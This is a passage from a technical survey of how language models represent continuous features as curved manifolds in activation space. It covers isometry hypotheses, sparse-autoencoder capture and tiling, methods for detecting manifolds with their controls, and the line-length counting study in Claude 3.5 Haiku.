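According to the continuous correspondence hypothesis, $\phi_f$ is continuous and one-to-one, meaning that the direction doesn't jump as the value changes gradually and that different values get different directions. Modell and colleagues also assume that the feature is compact, which roughly means that it includes its endpoints and doesn't extend to infinity. The reverse map is then continuous too, so nearby directions belong to nearby values.

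The directions together form the representation manifold, a bent and stretched copy of the feature (the two are homeomorphic). An interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

This rules out, for example, representing the dates of the year along a curve with two ends. Either 31 December and 1 January would be far apart, which breaks continuity, or two different dates would share a direction. Storing the temperature as $(z,z^2)$ also fails if it can cross zero. The vector points almost exactly along the positive first axis just above zero, and in nearly the opposite direction just below it. At zero the vector vanishes, so a text about a temperature of zero would have the same representation as one that doesn't mention temperature.

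### From cosine similarity to distance

A continuous correspondence preserves neighbours but not distances, so January could take up half of the loop of dates. The second hypothesis excludes this by using cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. It equals 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The hypothesis is that there is a smooth function $g$, decreasing at zero, and some distance $\varepsilon$ such that

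$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)\quad\text{whenever } d(z,z')\le\varepsilon .$$

In other words, the similarity of two close values depends only on the distance between them. Two consecutive dates must be as similar in January as in July.

The main theorem concerns the lengths of paths, where a path is a continuous route from one value to another. To measure a path, we mark points along it, add up the distances between successive points, and see what total this approaches as the points get closer together. Let $\eta$ be a path of finite length through the feature and $\gamma$ the corresponding path on the manifold. Under the two hypotheses,

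$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta).$$

Because the factor is the same everywhere on the feature, path lengths agree up to a choice of unit, and the shortest path between two values corresponds to the shortest path between their directions. Spaces that match in this way are called isometric.

The proof depends on what happens over short steps. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product, so

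$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2\big(g(0)-g(d^2)\big)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

Each short step on the manifold is therefore about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the feature. The error in a step is at most proportional to $d^2$. Halving the length of each step doubles the number of steps but divides the bound on each error by four, so the total error goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

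Dates of the year are one example. If $\theta$ is a date's angle around the year, the simplest code is the circle $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. Two dates $d$ days apart have similarity $\cos(2\pi d/365)$, so the factor is $2\pi/365$, or about 0.017 per day. A full year has length 6.28, the circumference of the circle. Another code adds a wave with twice the frequency, $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta,\cos2\theta,\sin2\theta)/\sqrt2$. It forms a loop in four dimensions and also satisfies both hypotheses.

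| Days apart | Similarity, circle | Path length, circle | Similarity, four-dimensional loop | Path length, four-dimensional loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| 106 | −0.25 | 1.82 | −0.56 | 2.89 |
| 182 | −1.00 | 3.13 | 0.00 | 4.95 |

On the four-dimensional loop, dates half a year apart have higher cosine similarity than dates 106 days apart. Cosine similarity therefore does not reliably indicate large distances, but in every row, path length is still proportional to the number of days between dates.

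### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features. They embedded colours and dates with a text embedding model from OpenAI, using inputs such as "1st January" and sentences that name a colour. For the years of the twentieth century, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, filtered through an SAE as Engels and colleagues had done. In three-dimensional plots, the colours and dates formed rough loops, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel, and the years formed a winding curve. The days and months that Engels and colleagues had plotted as circles in Mistral also bent noticeably in a third dimension.

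Modell and colleagues checked whether the years were in the correct order along the curve. They connected each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each point's distance through this network from the average position of 1900. The Kendall rank correlation with the true order was 0.97, so more than 98% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The Spearman rank correlation was over 0.99. These correlations support the continuous correspondence hypothesis, but they can't test isometry because they ignore the spacing between years.

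Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve weren't proportional to the number of years between points, because recent years were spread further apart. They then replaced each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, since GPT-2 came out in 2019, which makes the step from 1998 to 1999 almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. With this metric, distances along the curve had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with distances in the feature. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 with the ordinary calendar metric, although cosine similarity didn't follow the metric at large distances. Modell and colleagues describe isometry as only weakly plausible for colours.

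The result for dates is the most convincing, because Modell and colleagues had conjectured its metric at the start. But they chose the logarithmic metric for calendar years after the plain one had failed, and tested it on the same activations. The evidence for the logarithmic metric would be better if the same formula, with the release year changed, fitted a different model.

They also had some freedom in preparing the data. Isometry with a simple metric generally required first projecting the activations onto a few dimensions. The discarded dimensions often have clear structure, so they doubt that these are just noise and suggest that similarity in meaning is richer than their simple metrics capture. One false connection between neighbours can also create a shortcut that distorts manifold distances, and they often had to remove such connections by hand.

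### Why a network might bend a line

One dimension is enough to represent years, but the curve that represents them winds through several. Modell and colleagues' explanation is that the shape of a manifold determines what the next layer can compute from it with a linear function.

Suppose a layer stores only a temperature $z$ and the next layer needs to detect mild weather, between 15 and 25 degrees. A linear function of $z$ either always rises or always falls, so it can detect temperatures above or below a threshold but not a range in the middle. If the layer stores $(z,z^2)$ instead, the next layer can compute

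$$40z-z^2-375 = 25-(z-20)^2,$$

which is positive only between 15 and 25. A single neuron that sets negative values to zero will then respond only to mild weather.

More generally, if a layer stores $1,z,z^2,\dots,z^p$ along separate directions, a linear function can compute any polynomial in $z$ of degree up to $p$. Modell and colleagues add one more direction to keep the vectors at length 1, so the interval becomes a curve in $p+2$ dimensions (five for cubic polynomials). Their working hypothesis, which they consider reasonable, is that networks arrange their representations so that linear functions can compute as much as possible. However, extra dimensions take up capacity, which would favor bending a feature's representation only as much as later layers need.

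Modell (2026) develops this idea in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Any manifold in $d$ dimensions can be written as

$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z),$$

where the $u_k$ are vectors and the $f_k$ are functions of the feature's value. A linear probe can compute exactly the weighted sums of these functions, plus a constant. We can therefore describe a manifold either by its shape or by the functions that a linear probe can read from it.

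Modell estimated these functions for layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. A linear probe could recover much more than the release date, and after a suitable rotation the five best-predicted functions roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the 32 best-predicted functions picked out individual states. When Modell added vectors that traced the manifold of dates, the model's completions shifted toward the chosen year, so the model seems to use the manifold. The method assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for release dates because the mix of songs, films and books probably changes over time.

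*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports another strongly bent feature in MolmoBot, a system that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. One layer of MolmoBot encodes the distance to a target along one direction when the target is near and along a nearly perpendicular direction when it is far. A linear probe for distance could easily miss this bend, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature's shape in directions the probe doesn't use.

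The bending has other possible explanations. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) investigates whether some of it comes from arranging related features in different domains so that simple mappings can compare them. Circles may also reflect symmetries in the statistics of language, which a later section covers.

### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, drop the metric and keep the manifolds. In their "additive mixture of manifolds", an activation vector is

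$$a(x)=\sum_{i\in S}f_i(m_i),\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i .$$

Each $\mathcal M_i$ is a compact smooth manifold with far fewer dimensions than activation space, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $f_i$ maps the manifold into activation space. The set $S$ of features present is a small fraction of all features. If each manifold fits in a subspace of $k_i$ dimensions, superposition occurs when the $k_i$ add up to more than the dimension of the layer. For example, 2,000 features with three-dimensional subspaces would have to overlap in a 4,096-dimensional layer.

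The LRH is the special case in which each manifold is a ray, such as the multiples $t\,[2.0,-0.3]$ with $t\ge0$ for "dogs". Choosing a point on each ray and adding the points gives the original formula. (Because a compact manifold can't extend to infinity, the rays have to stop at some maximum strength.)

The general version requires neither one-dimensionality nor intensity scaling, and keeps only additivity from the original formula. The temperature feature represented on a parabola qualifies, even if it crosses zero, because a manifold can have any smooth shape.

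Bhalla and colleagues use this model to prove results about SAEs, and say explicitly that they don't claim networks satisfy it. They also report curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for temperature, age, colour and other features. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. This fits a continuous feature for temperature, but is weaker evidence of one for days, because probabilities could also shift smoothly between two separate points, and Gupta and colleagues found little that was meaningful between the days.

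### Features that are functions

The features discussed so far each have one value at a time, but a network that is unsure of the day might represent a probability for every day. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature field as a feature whose value is a function over some space. One example is a belief that assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. Another is a value function, which in reinforcement learning assigns each state the reward an agent can expect from it.

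They detect feature fields with linear field probes. Instead of a single vector of weights, a linear field probe has a vector $\Psi(z)$ for every point $z$ of the space, and it estimates the function at that point as

$$F_x(z)=\Psi(z)\cdot a(x).$$

Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the vectors $\Psi(z)$ completely determines which functions the network can represent in this way. This is because the function for a given input is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $\Psi$, with the fixed activations $a(x)$ as the weights.

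This restriction can be severe. Suppose the probe vectors for the seven days are $(1,\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, with the days evenly spaced around a circle. Every function the network can represent is then a constant plus a wave with one peak. If a text implies that a meeting is equally likely to be on Monday or Thursday, the closest available function, by squared error, gives 0.20 each to Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.16 each to Monday and Thursday. The network could represent every possible belief about the days only if the probe vectors spanned seven dimensions.

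The definition of a feature field doesn't assume that a feature is a number, but it still assumes linear readout, since the probe is linear at every point of the space. It also doesn't require the activation vector to be a sum of separate contributions.

### Belief manifolds

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. In this experiment, the model's "belief" is its estimate of the distribution. The model's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities were close to the true distribution. A reproduction on LessWrong, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, also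 found outputs close to normal distributions with the right mean and variance.

When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations in layer 14 formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second smooth curve, perpendicular to the first. They also trained linear probes to distinguish nine values of the mean, which were 87% accurate in the earliest layer and 99% in the last, compared with about 11% by chance.

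The probes also formed a field, with directions that changed gradually with the mean. Sarfati and colleagues could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. This interpolation is similar to predicting unseen combinations from familiar ones, and it wouldn't work for an arbitrary set of points. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve. If the means had been on a straight line, one direction would have put them all in order.

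Sarfati and colleagues warn that the geometry of the probes differs from the geometry of the activations. The probe vectors are the directions that distinguish one mean from another, while the curve shows where the activations are. A strongly curved manifold can still have a simple linear readout, just as an ordinary feature's representation vector and probe vector can differ.

Interventions showed that the curvature matters. Setting the activation to the midpoint between the average activations for means of 300 and 700 gave an output with a mean of about 500 but far too large a spread. Moving the activation along the curve instead shifted the mean and mostly kept the standard deviation near 100.

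The model's own updates didn't follow this curve. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but the output became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The wider spread is reasonable after surprising data, which suggests that points away from the curve can also represent sensible beliefs.

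### Fixing the metric in advance

The metric-space definition excludes nothing if we can choose the metric after seeing the activations. Take any set of distinct vectors of length 1, and define the distance between two values as the distance between their vectors. Then

$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z')=1-\tfrac12\,d(z,z')^2$$

holds exactly, so the second hypothesis is true with $g(s)=1-s/2$, and path lengths match with a factor of 1. This works for seven random vectors as well as it does for a circle.

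A less artificial example is a scrambled week, with the days around the circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. This order doesn't fit the calendar, but it perfectly fits a metric that counts the two-day jumps between days. Under that metric, Monday, Wednesday and Friday are neighbours, while Saturday and Sunday are as far apart as possible. We can therefore use the definition to distinguish the weekend from an arbitrary set of days only if we have an independent reason to measure distance by the calendar.

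Even with the calendar metric, the two hypotheses don't rule out the scrambled week. Every map from separate points is continuous, and the condition on similarity only has to hold up to some distance $\varepsilon$. If we set $\varepsilon$ to half a day, no two different days are close enough for the condition to apply. The theorem doesn't help either, because there are no continuous paths between separate values. The same is true of all hierarchical features.

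For these cases we need the stronger requirement that similarity falls with distance over the whole range. In the correct order, days one, two and three days apart have similarities of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. In the scrambled order, the similarities are −0.90, 0.62 and −0.22. Similarity is an exact function of calendar distance in both orders, so testing only for some functional relationship would not distinguish them.

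Modell and colleagues propose the metric by hand and then test it, which they note is hard for features such as emotions, where there is no obvious metric to start from. Learning the metric from the activations would avoid this problem but bring back the triviality, unless something limited the choice of metric. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compares several candidate shapes on the same activations, so each metric is at least tested against alternatives. It finds that different time-related features form different shapes, including circles, lines and clusters.

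Like irreducibility, the metric depends on the coordinates of activation space. Suppose we double all lengths along the first axis of the circle of dates and adjust the next layer to compensate. Once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, a day in early January takes up a quarter as much of the loop as a day in early April, so the calendar metric no longer fits. The continuous correspondence still holds, because an invertible linear map keeps different directions different. The order of the years in GPT-2 is therefore a more secure finding than their logarithmic spacing. Sarfati and colleagues cite a proposal to base distance on how much the model's output distributions differ, which would avoid this dependence on coordinates.

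We can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points, and even the bare points count as a zero-dimensional manifold. Calling a set of activations a manifold therefore says little unless the curve also predicts values that weren't used to fit it, as the interpolated probes do. The interpretability company Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* (2026) calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Several Goodfire researchers worked with Bhalla, who is more careful about the word "manifold". Bhalla and colleagues describe it as partly convention and partly hope, and treat the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption that real representations may not satisfy.

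### What stays linear

| Proposal | What a feature is | Additivity | Intensity scaling | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modell and colleagues | A metric space | Kept | Kept | Not required |
| Modell | A topological space (values with neighbours but no distances) | Kept | Dropped | Not required, but used to find the manifold |
| Bhalla and colleagues | A manifold | Kept | Dropped | Not required |
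| Yocum and colleagues | A function over a space | Not required | Not required | Kept at every point |

All four proposals drop one-dimensionality, but the three that describe how activation vectors are built still treat each vector as a sum of features. The belief manifolds give a reason to doubt this. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the displacement along the mean curve to the displacement along the standard deviation curve. In this parallelogram test on curves, the predicted points didn't match the actual averages. The researchers suggest that the two parameters may interact non-linearly.

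Such an interaction is expected if distances between activations reflect differences between distributions. Normal distributions with means of 400 and 450 share about 21% of their probability when both have a standard deviation of 20, and about 90% when both have a standard deviation of 200. The same change in the mean should therefore move the activations much further when the standard deviation is small, but additivity requires it to move them equally far in both cases.

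A defender of additivity can reply that the mean and the standard deviation are one feature with a two-dimensional value. The curved sheet of activations is then a single manifold, which only has to add to other features, such as the topic of the text. This may well be right, but any two features that fail to add can be merged in the same way. If we keep merging, we end up with one manifold that contains every activation vector, and additivity becomes trivially true. Bhalla and colleagues' definition limits this by requiring each manifold to have few dimensions, but it doesn't specify when two features should count as one. The irreducibility test was meant to decide that, but its result changes with the data.

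*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead lets a feature's path depend on context. It defines "realized geometry" as the set of points $\phi_i(z;c)$ traced when only feature $i$ varies in context $c$, together with the map that produces them. If additivity holds, changing the context only shifts the path, which Gupta and colleagues found to be mostly true of weekdays. If it fails, the path can also turn, stretch or bend. The definition therefore allows for interactions like the one between the mean and the standard deviation, but unless something restricts how the path can change, it amounts to a lookup table with a separate curve for each context.

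## How manifold features are detected, and when one is a single feature

To test whether a feature traces a curve in activation space, researchers first have to separate that curve from the many other features that contribute to every activation vector. One main method is to look for groups of SAE dictionary entries that belong together. The other is to label inputs with the feature's value and search for directions in which the activations change with the label. Both methods can produce convincing curves that the data don't justify.

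### What it takes for an SAE to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues define what it means for an SAE to capture a manifold $\mathcal M$ that lies in a $k$-dimensional space. A fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ dictionary entries has to reconstruct every point on it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal M.$$

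Here $d_i$ is the vector of entry $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its activation. If dates lie on a circle, for example, two entries must serve as axes for the whole year.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions for this. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between any two entries. If some $k$ entries span the manifold's space, $\mu<1/(2k-1)$, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error at most proportional to $\lambda$.

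The proof compares the SAE's activations with the unique coefficients that express each point using the right $k$ entries. Both produce nearly the same vector, so the differences between them, multiplied by the corresponding entries, must sum to nearly zero. Because the entries are so close to perpendicular, this can happen only if the differences are small. The SAE therefore puts little activation on any other entries, and dropping them changes the reconstruction only slightly.

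The idealised decoder replaces the trained encoder with a search procedure that may use negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. Without negative activations, two entries can represent only points in the wedge between them. They can capture a circle if its centre is far enough from zero for the whole circle to fit inside the wedge. A circle centred on zero needs at least three entries in its plane, and any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute dot product of at least 0.5, which is above the theorem's limit of 1/3 for a circle. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that ordinary SAEs often can't reach, even for simple shapes.

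### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE with more than $k$ entries available for the manifold can assign different entries to different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and compare it to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. They distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution.

| Regime | Entries used for the manifold | Entries active at one point | Relation between entries |
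|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | All of them | Active together |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or a few | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | A subset that overlaps with its neighbours' | Some of each |

For the circle of dates, shattering might mean one entry for each month. In dilution, several redundant entries would be active on any date, and the set of active entries would change gradually over the year. All three regimes can reconstruct the activations well, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

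To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers. It contains 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, which they placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of points from four of the manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 entries on two million data points, allowing between 3 and 25 entries to be active at once. For each manifold, they selected the few entries that best matched its true contribution, switched off all the others, and measured how much of the contribution remained.

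Capture was best when about four entries could be active. With fewer, the SAE divided manifolds among unrelated groups of entries, and with many more it diluted them. But the best score needn't mean complete capture, since the manifolds need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, and capturing four at once takes about ten active entries. The benchmark is also easy in that all 48 manifolds together need only about 126 dimensions, so they would almost fit into the space without superposition, although their random placement makes them overlap.

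The SAEs trained on a real model were in the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance (16, according to their table). They tested these SAEs on features such as temperature, age, colour and calendar years. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected entries had passed the manifold's dimension. For the calendar-year feature, most SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

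Individual entries differed between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed much more closely when the researchers compared their activations only on points from a given manifold. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' suggestion that the reproducible unit is sometimes a subspace that each SAE divides differently.

Some dictionaries consist of points instead of directions and reconstruct each activation vector as a weighted average of nearby points. These can follow a curved surface closely, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that they don't separate manifolds that are added together. If a text mentions a day of the week and a month, each point in the dictionary has to stand for a combination of the two. Covering every combination of seven days and twelve months takes 84 points, while an additive code needs only 19 vectors, one for each day and each month.

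### Grouping entries by when they are active

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, researchers have to work out which entries belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped entries with similar directions, but entries for the same manifold needn't point in similar directions. Four entries at right angles around a circle have cosine similarities of 0 and −1, so a cutoff of 0.5, like the one they used for Mistral, would leave all four unconnected. If the SAE captured the circle perfectly with two entries, one for each axis, those would be unconnected too.

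Bhalla and colleagues instead group entries by when they are active. They record only whether each entry is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between entries $i$ and $j$, given the states of all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other.

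Couplings differ from ordinary correlations. Suppose A and B have a coupling of 1, as do B and C, while A and C have none and every $h_i$ is zero. The states of A and C then have a correlation of 0.58, entirely because both are coupled to B. A method based on correlation would link A and C directly, while the Ising model wouldn't.

The next step is to group strongly coupled entries into communities, ignoring the sign of the couplings. Mutual exclusion therefore counts as evidence that entries belong together, as it should if they tile a manifold. The final step is to check whether variance drops sharply after the first few principal components of each community's activations, which would suggest a low-dimensional structure.

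Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three entries each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test covered only nine entries, and it doesn't show that the Ising model improves on the simpler measure. On a full SAE, the method found communities for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and one that seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

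Mutual exclusion is weak evidence for a single feature, though. Dog breeds also exclude each other if a text usually mentions one at a time, and three separate breeds fit in a low-dimensional space. A community of entries for breeds could therefore pass every step of the method, even though the breeds have no meaningful order and no intermediate values. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping after training as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the pattern of activity.

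### Comparing shapes for one feature

With labelled data, researchers can test a particular shape directly. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* does this in four steps:

1. Give each input a number for the feature's value, such as a date expressed as a fraction of the year.
2. For each candidate shape, specify the distance that any two values should have. On a line, this is the difference between the numbers. On a circle, it is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle. For clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones.
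3. Find the linear map $W$ from activation space to three dimensions that best reproduces these distances.
4. Measure the remaining mismatch, called stress, on inputs that weren't used to find $W$.

If $d_{ij}$ is the intended distance between inputs $i$ and $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activation vectors, the stress is

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wa_i-Wa_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

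The researchers compared seven shapes on questions about time, using models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The best-fitting shape depended on the question as well as the feature. When a prompt listed people with dates and asked who was first, a circle usually best fitted the activations at the end of the prompt. When the same dates came before "The only person born in spring is", clusters fitted best. Lengths of time fitted a logarithmic line, but the lengths in the dataset were spaced roughly logarithmically, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may be an artefact.

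Their controls test whether $W$ could fit any labels and whether the model uses the subspace. In a test with durations, $-\log S$, which is higher for a better fit, was between 2.17 and 2.60 for the true labels in three models and about 0.5 for shuffled labels. Adding noise to the subspace in the first layer reduced the model's accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until those subspaces had about 100 dimensions.

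Neither control shows that the best-scoring shape is the right one. The scores for different shapes were often so close that the researchers needed many repeated samples to rank them. One possible reason is that activations can contain several shapes at once. Suppose a network stores a date $y$ as the helix $(y,\cos 2\pi y,\sin 2\pi y)$. Keeping the first coordinate gives a line, and keeping the other two gives a circle, so both hypotheses would have zero stress. Low stress for a circle shows that a linear map can extract a circle, and a later layer could do the same, but the representation may also contain other structure.

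Features with few values cause a further problem. $W$ can map the seven days onto any arrangement, including a week in scrambled order, just as a linear probe can fit any set of weekdays. Testing on new sentences about the same days doesn't reveal this, and neither does shuffling the labels separately for each sentence. A better control, like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, would give each day a new position and keep it the same in every sentence. If the scrambled week fitted as well as the real one, the circle would be weak evidence that the model represents the days in their usual order.

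### Finding the shape from the data

Modell's Manifold Probe, the method behind the maps of release dates and places described earlier, doesn't require a shape in advance. It first looks for a function $f$ of the feature's value $z$ that a linear probe can predict as accurately as possible:

$$\min_{f,w,b}\ \mathbb E\Big[\big(f(z)-w\cdot a(x)-b\big)^2\Big].$$

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f=0$ would be a perfect solution. A penalty for sharp bends keeps the function from fitting noise. The method then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For each function $f_k$, a regression finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activation vectors vary with $f_k$. Adding the terms $u_kf_k(z)$ gives an estimate of the manifold.

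The main safeguard is to test each function on data that the probe hasn't seen. Modell trained on half of the songs, films and books (about 14,750 titles for 4,096 dimensions) and tested on the other half. The most predictable function was almost the release date itself, and an ordinary linear probe for the date did about as well. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude. The evidence was weaker for the functions that roughly separated the decades, which had a held-out $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

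The shift in the model's completions toward a chosen year, described earlier, comes from an experiment on 1,400 titles. For each year in a seven-decade range, Modell added that year's vector to the activations, one layer at a time, and measured how often the model completed the sentence with a year within two years of the target. The effect was largest around layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely to answer with a year at all, so the added vectors hadn't simply disrupted it. Modell compared these results with runs that had no added vector, which is a weaker control than adding vectors of the same length in random directions.

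The method can find a false manifold if its independence assumption fails, as it may for release dates. If $\eta$ is the contribution of everything else in the text, the average activation vector for inputs with value $z$ is

$$\mathbb E[a(x)\mid z]=\phi(z)+\mathbb E[\eta\mid z].$$

The second term is constant under independence. But if the titles shift gradually from mostly books to mostly songs, the second term moves smoothly from "book" to "song", and the probe would find a manifold of dates even if the network represented no dates.

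### Counting characters in a line

One thoroughly studied manifold in a large language model represents the number of characters on the current line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the character count, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. The input doesn't include the count, because it consists of tokens without length labels.

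The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones for widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The average activation vectors for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, not the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. Six principal components account for 95% of the variation between these vectors.

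They also examined the same activations with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers. Its dictionary had ten million entries, and ten of these features respond to the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35–55 characters, and the ranges are wider for features that respond to higher counts. Usually two are active at a time. Together, the ten closely reproduce the curve, with slight kinks near the feature vectors.

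Interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Removing it substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the last line of the prompt had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true character count with the average for other counts. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

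The curve also helps to explain how the model detects the end of a line. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the current token with earlier ones using dot products. For illustration, suppose that a count of $i$ characters lies at angle $i\alpha$ on a circle and a line width of $k$ lies at angle $k\alpha$. If a head rotates the count by $5\alpha$ before the comparison, the dot product is

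$$\cos\big((i+5-k)\alpha\big),$$

which is largest when five characters remain. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps rising with $i$ and has no peak at the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something similar. Probe vectors for the count and the width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head transforms them. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes numbers of remaining characters that a single head's output would not. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

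### When a smooth curve is an artefact

Principal component analysis (PCA) can produce a smooth curve even when the data have much less structure than the curve. Suppose that each of the twelve months has a vector of length 1, with a similarity of 0.5 to the months on either side and 0 to all the others. A plot of the vectors' first two principal components shows a perfect circle of evenly spaced points in calendar order, even though the vectors don't lie near any plane.

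This happens because the similarity between two months depends only on how far apart they are. Whenever this is true of values around a loop, the principal components are waves. Here the first two are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year. Their plane contains only 37% of the variation, and the next two pairs of components contain 30% and 20%. Ordered values that don't loop, such as years, often produce an arch for the same reason. A circle or an arch in a PCA plot is therefore evidence that neighbouring values have similar vectors, but not that the network stores them on a circle or an arch.

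Gurnee and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain ripples in the character-count curve. They start with points around a loop, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, and project them onto five dimensions. After the projection, the similarity between two points falls below zero as the distance between them grows, then rises again further away. They argue that the ripples in Haiku reflect a real trade-off, because the model has to keep many counts distinct in few dimensions. In support of this, six components contain nearly all the variation in the average vectors, and the ripples also appear in the cosine similarities between those vectors, which don't depend on a plot.

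Even real similarity between neighbours may come from a different property. The number of tokens since the last line break would produce nearly the same curve as the number of characters, since tokens average about four characters. The mechanism is more useful evidence here than the plot, because the first-layer heads that build the count start from the number of tokens but then adjust the estimate up for long tokens and down for short ones. Rewrapping the same prose at many widths also makes it unlikely that the curve reflects what the text is about. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control for weekdays by putting all seven days into the same excerpts.

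Each control rules out a different mistake:

| Possible mistake | Control |
|---|---|
| The method would fit any labels | Shuffled labels, kept consistent for each value |
| The curve only passes through the points used to fit it | Prediction of values left out of the fit |
| PCA turns local similarity into a global shape | Share of variance in the plotted dimensions, and distances in the full space |
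| Another property changes along with the feature | The same texts with only the feature changed |
| The network doesn't use the curve | Interventions, compared with random subspaces or directions |

### Ten features or one curve

All these controls could succeed without settling whether the character count is one feature or ten. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual views of the same object. The count can be described as a pattern of activity across ten features or as a position on one curve, and both descriptions determine the same activation vectors, apart from reconstruction error. Interventions on the whole subspace can't distinguish between them, because they change the ten features and the position on the curve together.

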